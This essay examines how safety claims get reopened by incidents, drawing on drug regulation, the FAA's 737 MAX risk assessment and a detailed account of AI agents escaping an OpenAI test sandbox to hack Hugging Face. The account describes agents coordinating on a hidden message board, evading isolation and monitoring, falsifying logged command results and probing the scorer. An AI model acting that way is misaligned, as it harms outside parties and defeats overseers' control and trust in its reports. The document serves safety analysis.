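AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, test results and known problems. To serve as reference safety information, a card would need a table of specific, observed harmful behaviours. For each behaviour, the table would give the number of cases, the number of tasks in which it could have occurred, and the worst result so far.

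In this invented entry, a model blocked by a permission error uses a password it found but was not given for the task. It did this in 6 of 40,000 tasks, and only read files each time. The table below applies the drug-trial test to four customer reports.

| Report | Expected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds a password and reads a file with it | Yes | The card lists this behaviour |
| The model finds a password and deletes a customer's records with it | No | The result is more severe |
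| The model tricks an employee into revealing a password | No | The card does not list this behaviour |
| A customer finds 60 cases of the listed behaviour in 40,000 similar tasks | No | The rate is ten times higher |

If the card instead warned that the model "may take unauthorised actions", all four would look expected. A drug regulator would reject that wording for the same reason it rejects "infections". It would also reject an entry based only on what other companies' models had done.

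Some of the rules would need changing. A popular model handles so many conversations that even a very rare behaviour could occur twice in a day, so requiring more than one case would exclude very little. AI developers also have no shared dictionary like MedDRA, so two companies could describe the same behaviour in different words. They would need to define "serious", perhaps using the severity tiers in AI incident laws. Evidence of causation would be hardest to get for harms such as a user's mental health crisis, because these crises also happen to people who never use the model and developers seldom have a control group.

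A new model would start with an empty list, just as a drug's list for adults doesn't carry over to young children. Its developer would have to report many familiar problems again in the first few weeks, but would also learn which of them the new model still had. Someone outside the company would have to approve additions to the card, and each incident would have to be checked against the version in force on the day it happened. Otherwise the developer could add an embarrassing incident to the card afterwards and call it expected.

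## Airliners: unsafe conditions and numerical risk limits

Aviation regulators rely partly on numbers to decide how to respond when a part fails on an airliner, whereas drug regulators set no figure for how much more often a known reaction must occur before it counts as new. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates how many people a fault will kill if nobody repairs it and compares the result with a limit. In December 2018, after a Boeing 737 MAX had crashed, the FAA used this method and let the model keep flying, and a second MAX crashed three months later.

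### When a certified aircraft becomes unsafe

A regulator certifies the design of an airliner before airlines may carry passengers in it. From then on, the claim at stake is that aircraft built to that design are still safe enough to fly. If the FAA stops believing this, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule that can require an inspection, a new part or a different procedure. Under 14 CFR 39.5, in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds that:

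- an unsafe condition exists in a product, such as an aircraft or an engine; and
- other products built to the same design probably share that condition or will develop it.

The FAA needs a directive when the designers made a bolt too weak, because every aircraft of that type has the problem, but not when a mechanic forgets a bolt, which makes only one aircraft unsafe.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies almost the same test under its rule 21.A.3B. Its guidance defines a condition as unsafe if there is factual evidence, from service, analysis or tests, that an event may occur that would kill people, greatly reduce safety margins, or overload the pilots so badly that nobody could rely on them. The condition is not unsafe if someone shows that the event's probability is within the limits used for certification. The definition also covers crash survival equipment that doesn't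 work, so an escape slide that fails to inflate can make an aircraft type unsafe before anyone has needed the slide.

### From a fault to an expected number of deaths

Until 2011 the FAA had no formal method for assessing the risk from most airliner faults, and its engineers relied mainly on judgement, according to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. The agency then adopted the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets out the calculation. An engineer traces the chain of events from the fault to an accident, such as a crash or a runway overrun, and estimates seven quantities. The values below are for an invented fuel valve that sometimes sticks.

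| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| How often the valve sticks | 10 times in 10 million flight hours, or once per million hours |
| Daily use of each aircraft | 10 hours |
| Average number of aircraft | 1,000 |
| Time until the fleet retires | 10,000 days, about 27 years |
| Chance that a stuck valve leads to a crash | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of the people aboard who die in such a crash | 80% |
| People aboard | 200 |

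Fleet risk is the product of all seven factors. The fleet will fly 10 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours, so the valve will stick about 100 times and cause an expected 0.1 crashes. At 160 deaths per crash, that makes 16 expected deaths.

Individual risk is the chance that a given person aboard dies in an hour of flight. It leaves out fleet size and the number of passengers. Here it is 0.000001 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0000000008, or less than one in a billion.

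The draft compares these results with several limits.

| Measure | Limit | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk if nobody acts | 3 deaths | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Individual risk if nobody acts | 1 in 10 million per hour | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk until the repair is done | 3 deaths, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight | Deciding how soon to repair |
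| Individual risk until the repair is done | 1 in 1 million per hour | Considering urgent action |
| Individual risk until the repair is done | 1 in 100,000 per hour | Stopping passenger flights |

The risk from the valve is far above the limit for the fleet but less than a hundredth of the limit for an individual. The risk to a passenger on any one flight is small, but it adds up over the many flights the fleet will make. A dangerous fault in only five aircraft could exceed the individual limit while staying below the fleet limit.

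For aircraft with fewer than 150 people aboard, engineers count the share of occupants killed instead of the number. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, and a crash that kills half counts as 0.5. The limit is 0.02, which is 3 deaths divided by 150 occupants. Counting shares stops a small aircraft from being allowed more crashes just because each one kills fewer people.

Some inputs are hard to estimate. If a part has never failed, the handbook suggests dividing 0.693 by the hours flown so far. At the resulting failure rate, there would have been an even chance of seeing no failures. A design error present in every aircraft has no failure rate, so the engineer uses the frequency of the next event in the chain, such as a sensor fault that triggers the error. Engineers should use operating history or tests to estimate the chance that the fault leads to a crash. If they have neither, they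 can use certification data, expert opinion and finally their own judgement.

The limits are not binding. An FAA panel called the Corrective Action Review Board makes the decision and may consider other factors, though the draft says risk should come first. The FAA may also issue a directive before anyone has done the calculation. The manufacturer, which has the most to lose from a grounding, often supplies the data and can perform the whole analysis by agreement.

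### How long the aircraft may fly before the repair

Airlines can't repair a thousand aircraft overnight, so the FAA works out how many days the fleet can fly before the expected deaths reach the limit. The stuck valve causes 0.0016 expected deaths a day, so the total reaches the limit of three after 1,875 days, or about five years. Under the handbook, this is a maximum, and engineers should have the repair done as soon as reasonably practical.

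EASA's guidance starts from the risk to a single aircraft. The hourly chance that the fault destroys the aircraft, multiplied by the hours flown before the repair, should be no more than about 1.5 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 10 million per hour, airlines have 1,500 flying hours on average, or about six months, to make the repair. At 1 in a million they have 150 hours, or about three weeks. At 1 in 100,000 they have 15 hours, enough to fly the aircraft back to base. EASA offers these figures as an aid to engineering judgement.

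The two methods can give very different results because EASA's arithmetic leaves out the size of the fleet. The valve's hourly chance of destroying an aircraft is 1 in a billion, so EASA's arithmetic would allow 150,000 hours, which is more than the aircraft will fly before it retires. EASA's approach protects each passenger equally, whatever the aircraft type, while the FAA's fleet limit makes a fault more urgent when many aircraft share it.

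### The December 2018 assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS, new to the MAX, kept pushing the nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued a directive requiring airlines to tell pilots how to recover. According to FlightGlobal, the directive did not mention MCAS.

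The FAA completed its risk assessment on 3 December, and its review board considered it on 11 December. According to a 2020 report on the MAX by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff, the FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years. Even with the directive in force, the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes unless Boeing changed MCAS. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, including five people on the ground for every 100 aboard.

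The FAA also assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the other 99 were expected to react within 10 seconds.

The expected death toll was almost a thousand times the limit, and the FAA did not call the MAX safe as it was. It had already decided that Boeing must change MCAS and expected the new software by July 2019. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA later that year, said the assessment helped the agency decide how quickly to require the change. The review board considered the directive and Boeing's advice to pilots sufficient until the new software arrived. Boeing says its own analysis led to the same conclusion.

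Boeing kept delivering the aircraft, and the fleet had grown by nearly 150, to 387, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA completed another assessment on 12 March and grounded the MAX the next day. The directive that eventually returned it to service (FAA, 2022) required new flight control software, revised pilot procedures and a test of the sensors.

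### How much depended on the pilots

The House committee called the assumption about pilots a gross overestimate of their ability. Simple arithmetic shows that much depended on this assumption. If only the crew's response could prevent a crash after a false sensor reading, then 15.4 crashes, at one per 100 false readings, imply 1,540 false readings over the fleet's life. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, that is one false reading for every 94 years of flying by a single aircraft.

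If deliveries had continued, an average of roughly 400 aircraft would have been flying in the seven months before July 2019. They would have flown for about 233 aircraft-years and had two or three false readings. The table shows what to expect from those readings if more or fewer crews lost control.

| Crews that lose control | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected deaths before July 2019 | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
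|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 47 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 237 | 71% |

These are rough figures. If the 30 years ran from the first delivery to the last retirement, the fleet would have been smaller for much of that time, and the risk to each aircraft could be about twice as high.

The decision to change MCAS did not depend on the assumed share of crews who would lose control. Keeping expected deaths over the fleet's life to three would have required a share of no more than about 1 in 97,000, which nobody would have believed. But the decision to keep flying until July depended almost entirely on the assumption. At 1 in 100, the chance of another crash looks small, though the five expected deaths would still exceed the limit in the current draft, whether that is three or one. (In 2018 the FAA was using the 2011 edition.) At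 1 in 10, the chance of a second crash was more than one in five.

EASA's calculation is just as sensitive to this assumption. If each aircraft flew 10 hours a day, the FAA's assumption would allow about 16 months for the repair, while assuming 1 in 10 would allow about seven weeks.

Even if crews had lost control after every false reading, the average individual risk would have been about 3 in a million per hour. That is enough for urgent action, but it would not have stopped passenger flights, because the draft sets that limit at 1 in 100,000. The average is low because false readings were rare, and it hides how dangerous the few affected flights were.

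A calculation like this has advantages over an engineer's general impression. It accounts for the size of the fleet, sets a deadline for the repair, and states the assumption about pilots in writing so that others can challenge it. But it helps only if people read it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that he didn't know the details of the assessment, and the FAA would not tell the committee who had known about it.

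### When the crash discredits an input

Engineers following the handbook check an assessment by using it to predict past events. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service when the Lion Air flight crashed, 19 months after the FAA certified the type. Even if all 240 had flown for all 19 months, the 2018 figures would predict only about 0.04 crashes, compared with the one that had happened.

That result should have worried the FAA, but one failure can't refute the claim that 99 crews in 100 will cope. The FAA also runs these assessments on aircraft that have crashed, so it will sometimes assess a type that was merely unlucky. And pilots now had instructions that the Lion Air crew had lacked.

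The four months between the directive and 10 March were a fairer test. By the same arithmetic, the growing fleet should have had about one false reading in that time. It had at least one, on the Ethiopian aircraft, and the crew lost control. The estimate of how often sensors would fail therefore looks reasonable, and the mistake was probably in the estimate about pilots.

The FAA had grounds to doubt that estimate in December. Boeing's design relied on pilots to recover if MCAS went wrong, and the Lion Air crash was direct evidence against relying on them. The risk assessment then used a favourable figure for pilot recovery. An event that undercuts a claim also undercuts any risk estimate that uses the claim as an input. An AI developer would repeat the error if an agent got past its monitor and the developer then used the monitor's old catch rate to estimate the remaining danger.

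Boeing had stronger evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to respond to this kind of fault in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

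Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how such a figure can arise. For a different assessment, he asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly to a certain failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle value. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

The FAA could have gathered better evidence by putting 30 ordinary airline crews through the failure in a simulator without warning. If 1 crew in 10 loses control, there is only about a 4% chance that all 30 recover. If 1 in 100 does, the chance is about 74%. Thirty recoveries would therefore have been good evidence against the worst rows of the table, and several failures would have been a strong reason to ground the aircraft. The trial couldn't have distinguished 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, and crews in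 a simulator may be more alert than crews on a routine flight. But it would have taken only weeks, and the FAA could have kept the fleet on the ground in the meantime. The US Department of Energy's contractors follow roughly that order, restricting a facility first and justifying normal operation afterwards.

On 17 December, two weeks after the assessment, a Boeing presentation to the FAA on how MCAS was developed and certified provided more evidence against the original safety argument. Boeing had identified false readings from a single sensor as a possible failure but left them out of its analysis of single and multiple failures. It had finished that analysis before it redesigned MCAS and had not repeated it. One of its hazard tables still used the system's preliminary limits. Some of the certification evidence therefore described an earlier version of MCAS than the one in service.

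Boeing concluded that none of this had broken FAA rules, and in early 2019 the FAA reached the same conclusion. Those conclusions were about compliance, not about whether the claim that MCAS was safe still had enough support. A TARAM analysis would not have addressed that question either, because the draft handbook instructs engineers not to use the method to validate or invalidate an earlier certification.

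### The National Academies' review and the FAA's new draft

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of the method. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 assessment with the reviewers, so their report deals with the method in general. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the handbook nor the FAA order behind it explained how the review board should account for uncertainty. An engineer could give the board a figure of 15.4 without saying whether the true value might be 2 or 200.

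The report made 13 recommendations, which FLYING says came with timelines of 6 to 18 months. The reviewers wanted the FAA to measure how flight crews, cabin crews and mechanics perform in a wide range of conditions, to replace guesses like 1 in 100 with data. They also wanted independent reviewers to check assessments of significant in-flight incidents, and a more quantitative analysis of failures, modelled on the one used for American nuclear power stations.

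The FAA also had too few people who could do the work. The reviewers found only one recognised expert in the method, an engineer who had helped develop it, and no formal training course. Jones had heard from former colleagues that the FAA was already setting up a group to improve its assessments.

The FAA published its draft of a new handbook for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). Where engineers rely on judgement, the draft recommends that they repeat the calculation with a high and a low value, and it names human reliability as a typical input to vary. It recommends this particularly if the uncertainty is great, the possible accident is severe, or the result is more than two-thirds of the limit. An assessment like the one for the MAX would meet all three conditions. Separately, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments*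 (2024) tightened the safety assessments that manufacturers make before certification.

Under the draft, the review board considers how much confidence the figures deserve. But the draft sets no rule for the hardest decision, which is what to do when the low value is acceptable and the high value is not, as was the case for flying until July 2019.

Under the draft, engineers must also use their best estimate of a risk, not a deliberately cautious one. This makes sense for ranking hundreds of faults, because exaggerating one risk takes engineers away from another. It makes less sense for deciding whether to fly after an unexplained crash, when underestimating the risk can lead to the deaths of everyone on a plane, while overestimating it keeps planes out of service for some weeks.

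One of the draft's checks could lead engineers to lower risk estimates without good reason. In its example of cracks in a wing, the draft says an assessment is probably too pessimistic if it predicts more than 0.5 past accidents and none has happened. But if the true expected number is 0.5, there is a 61% chance of seeing no accidents, so an engineer who applied the check would usually lower an estimate that was already correct.

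The draft's other worked example, about an electrical fault in an entertainment system, supports the call for independent checking. The share of burnt-through cases that start an uncontrollable fire is 1 in 20 in the text but 1 in 4 in the worksheet. The worksheet also allows 400 days for the repair, when its inputs give more than 4,000. The example is fictional, and the FAA can correct it before the handbook becomes final, but a real assessment with a tenfold error would look just as precise.

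## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: finding which safeguard failed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several safeguards were meant to stop them, and each supported a different claim about why the testing was safe. Investigators need to work out what happened to each safeguard to know which claims to reopen. Engineers in other industries often start this work with a diagram called a bow-tie.

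### Bow-ties and barriers

A bow-tie diagram has at its centre the moment when people lose control of a hazard. Lines connect this moment to the threats that could cause it, on the left, and to its possible consequences, on the right. The barriers marked along these lines are safeguards meant to stop the hazard from leading to harm, or to limit the harm.

For the office lift, the hazard is a heavy car hanging in a shaft, and the central event is the car moving when it should be still. Overloading is one threat, and an alarm that keeps an overloaded car from starting is a barrier against it. On the right of the diagram, one consequence is the car hitting the bottom of the shaft, and the barrier is a catch that grips the rails. The diagram also shows factors that weaken barriers, such as skipped maintenance, which makes the brake less likely to hold but doesn't itself move the car.

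Investigators use barrier-failure analysis after an event to determine what went wrong with each barrier. Each of the four possible findings casts doubt on a different claim.

| Finding | Example: the lift's load alarm | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody fitted one | The barrier is in place |
| Failed | Its sensor had burnt out | The barrier works reliably |
| Bypassed | A mechanic moved the car from the control room, where the alarm has no effect | Every path runs through the barrier |
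| Inadequate | It worked, but only above 900 kg | The barrier is strong enough |

In all four cases an overloaded lift moved, but a new sensor would put right only one of them.

### From the first note to public disclosure

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task identifies a software flaw, and the model must build a working attack from it. Many copies of a model, called agents, work at the same time, each in its own isolated virtual computer, or sandbox. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from a shared internal package service that could reach the internet.

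The problem began in training, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

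On 26 June, during an ExploitGym run, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. On 5 July responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and rebuilt it with the known route blocked. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

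METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated what the agents did next. The first runs they examined date from about 21:00 UTC on 7 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI's log shows agents on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. A new message board appeared that day. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

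On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early the next morning agents began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and within a day they had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. In all, they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

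### Matching the signals to the claims

None of the accounts mentions a written safety case for the test environment, so the claims have to come from what OpenAI was evidently relying on:

- Isolation: agents under test cannot reach the internet.
- Separation: each agent works on its task alone.
- Monitoring: staff learn of a breach soon enough to stop it.
- Response: staff who learn of a breach halt the affected runs until the environment is secure.

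If the central event is an agent reaching the internet, isolation and separation are on the left of the bow-tie, and monitoring and response are mostly on the right.

| Date | What happened | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board | Rebuts isolation and separation |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the message board, and the run continued | Rebuts separation again, and rebuts response |
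| 5 July | After an outage, responders found the compromise of the package service | Undercuts isolation, which depended on that service. Rebuts monitoring, because agents had held control for nine days |
| 7 July | Evaluations resumed on the rebuilt service | Leaves isolation unsupported until somebody tests the new arrangement |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing | Rebuts isolation, separation and monitoring |
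| 19 July | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37 | Confirms that monitoring was far too late. Response worked, but slowly |

The internal team had a counterexample to the isolation claim in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It would not have met a severity threshold based on actual harm. It might not have met a novelty threshold either, because AI developers have known for years that models look for shortcuts, and an entry such as "models cheat on tasks" would have covered this case. Only a trigger tied to the isolation claim would clearly have applied.

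OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The responders hardly needed hindsight on 27 June, because they already knew that agents were exchanging messages and using a shared service to move through the network. Both contradicted the way OpenAI had set up the test. In the on-call staff's defence, a hacking test is bound to set off hacking alarms, but the package service was not any agent's assigned target. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff gave the advice they did.

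The 7 July decision on whether to resume had a different problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, explains that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or grasp the importance of the agents' communication. One team had already seen the board in May, and responders had traced it in June. For a trigger to work, the people who spot an event must be able to reach those who can reopen the argument.

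Those leaders repaired the compromised service. They removed a shared login, blocked the vulnerable routes, reported the flaw to the service's maker and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI mentions no test of whether agents could get out some other way. Its log records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, less than 12 hours after it came online. These attempts were a warning that the threat remained, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone saw them.

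OpenAI's investigation also found a near miss on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated research workload used six exposed Hugging Face credentials and created a repository on the site. A developer that noticed this at the time could have identified Hugging Face as a likely victim.

### What happened to each barrier

The block on direct internet access held, so the agents bypassed the isolation barrier through the package service. This casts doubt on the claim that a working block guards every path to the internet. Repairing one flaw in the service does little to restore that claim, and the agents soon used a different, previously unknown flaw.

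The sandboxes did not fully separate the agents. Each agent had its own, but they shared a package service that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. The agents didn't need to break in to build the first message board, because they could use the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

Monitoring is harder to classify because it had several parts. The network alert on 27 June worked. OpenAI also monitors models' written reasoning, but it had concentrated on models that help its staff write code rather than on research runs, so this barrier was largely absent. OpenAI says the system it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour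 after studying the incident, and they may do worse on a different kind of escape. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it.

The response failed on 27 June, when staff knew of a breach and let the run continue. On 5 July it was inadequate, because it dealt with the compromised service but did not revisit the wider safety argument. On 19 July staff stopped the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

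OpenAI has since set a stricter rule for serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. Like the US Department of Energy's procedure, this requires a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. It would probably have halted the run on 27 June if someone had classed the alert as serious. OpenAI is also writing "severity-based triggers". Despite the name, its examples include events that can happen before anyone is harmed, such as attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. These events directly contradict the isolation and separation claims.

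### What weakened the barriers

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely as any other to appear there. An agent with a large budget and no legitimate way to succeed had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to use the board.

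Training had also weakened the model's own inclination to stay within bounds, a barrier that the diagram could easily leave out. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the intrusion. Part of its training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. In some training tasks, it was rewarded after breaking into systems outside the task to get its answer. Over one training run, this kind of probing became more common, and agents' unauthorised sharing of data rose sharply.

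The rebuild in July erased the messages but could not undo the model's learned habit of leaving them, and the same model resumed running on 7 July. The late-May signals were therefore a reason to re-examine the training as well as the network. An environment that was safe for a model without such habits might not be safe for this one.

### Where the accounts differ or are silent

OpenAI is the only source for most of what its staff saw and decided. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. The period they covered is also slightly uncertain. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, while they give 26 June to 13 July but add that nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. No independent party has published an examination of the decisions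 made on 27 June and 7 July, which matter most for the response claim.

The most important disagreement is about whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says that agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they read, in which agents had falsified the recorded result of a command, though all the cases they found were small tests. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators say that they do. If the monitors use the same record, the monitoring claim has a further defeater, because a monitor is unreliable when the agent can change what the monitor reads.

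The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check their methods. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check them. If Wijk and colleagues are right, removing the answers from Hugging Face would not have removed the motive for the attack.

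The incident also weakens claims based on the test scores, unless OpenAI can exclude the affected runs. OpenAI uses such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it wants to know what one agent can do by legitimate means. A score is less informative about this if agents can pool their work or submit an answer without doing the task.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew the source of the intrusion, reports access to some internal datasets and credentials. The four code repositories appear in OpenAI's later account. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The staff used a downloadable model instead and analysed more than 17,000 recorded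 events in hours. On Hugging Face's own bow-tie diagram, those refusals were a factor that weakened the response. The company published a longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

None of the barriers clearly explains why the attack slowed down. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they could not find out why, and OpenAI's technical report does not mention it. Crediting a safeguard with this would be a mistake until someone identifies the cause. The attack might have gone much further if those agents had kept running.

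Wijk and colleagues describe several limits to their investigation. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information from their text, though they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

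### What the incident shows about deployed products

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its products. The agents had no filters to block dangerous hacking requests, no product instructions telling them to stay within bounds, and no second model to review risky actions. OpenAI had left the filters off to measure what the models could do without them. Because these safeguards weren't in use, the incident does not refute a claim that they work in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

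It doesn't support such a claim either. The evidence for that comes from experiments OpenAI ran afterwards, in which the product software and instructions reduced a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI tested. OpenAI describes some of these results as preliminary. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some risk in a large enough group of agents. If 700 would attack without the safeguards, about seven might still attack with them, assuming each decides independently. The agents on the message board did not decide independently, since they persuaded one another to join in.

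Some of the findings do apply to products. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It took part when the safeguards were off, which is evidence against any safety argument that relies on the model's good behaviour alone. An argument that relies on the product safeguards can still hold, but it now needs strong evidence that they work.

A safety case that covers only deployed products would miss this incident because the harm came from a test, a distinction that did not help Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, and that OpenAI was still pausing some of its model work in late August. Any developer that assumes its test environment is sealed therefore has a reason to check, even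 if its own logs show no breach.

### The limits of a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram contains only the paths that somebody thought of. OpenAI designed its network controls to deal with unauthorised connections, forbidden destinations and poor records of what a model did online. A diagram based on that list would have left out agents leaving each other notes on a package service. Unlike a worn lift brake, an agent with an impossible task may look for other paths and try everything within reach.

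An isolation barrier that seems strong for a single agent may be inadequate for a run with many agents. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents search independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If separation has also broken down, that agent can tell the others how it did it.

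The diagram also makes barriers look separate when they may depend on the same thing. The isolation and separation barriers both relied on the package service, and weaknesses in that service defeated both, which is called a common-cause failure. Monitoring was also at risk, because the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, though OpenAI does not report that the agents used them. OpenAI has concluded that controls must be independent, and it is adding a second layer of network isolation outside the sandbox.

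A bow-tie diagram also doesn't easily show events that feed back into their own causes. Its lines run once from left to right, but here a breach in May affected the training of the model that caused the breach in July. A consequence in one company's diagram can be a threat in another's. The intrusion into Hugging Face would appear at the end of OpenAI's diagram and at the start of Hugging Face's.

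Engineers can partly address this by listing everything each barrier needs to work, such as a login, a server or a particular member of staff. Anything listed for more than one barrier needs its own claim in the safety case and its own trigger. For OpenAI's test environment, the package service would have been listed under both isolation and separation, so the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken it over would have reopened both claims at once.

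## AI incident laws: how severe an event must be

Like most AI incident laws, California's uses a severity threshold. It may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents injured nobody and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The European Union sets lower thresholds, one of which covers events that have not yet harmed anyone.

### What the European rules count

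Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several outcomes. Two reporting duties use this definition. *Article 73*, which applies from 2 August 2026, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires developers to report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Measure 9.3 of the EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these Article 55 reports.

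| Outcome | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | 2 days | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| "the death of a person" | 10 days | 10 days |
| "serious harm to a person's health" | 15 days | 15 days |
| "serious harm to property or the environment" | 15 days | 15 days |
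| "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |

An incident that leads to a single death is severe enough. Near misses don't count, because the incident must have led to one of the listed outcomes. The code's five-day tier is the exception. It covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, even though the theft harms nobody until the thief uses them.

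Under the code, the time limit starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer can't wait until it has confirmed the cause. It must then update the EU's AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

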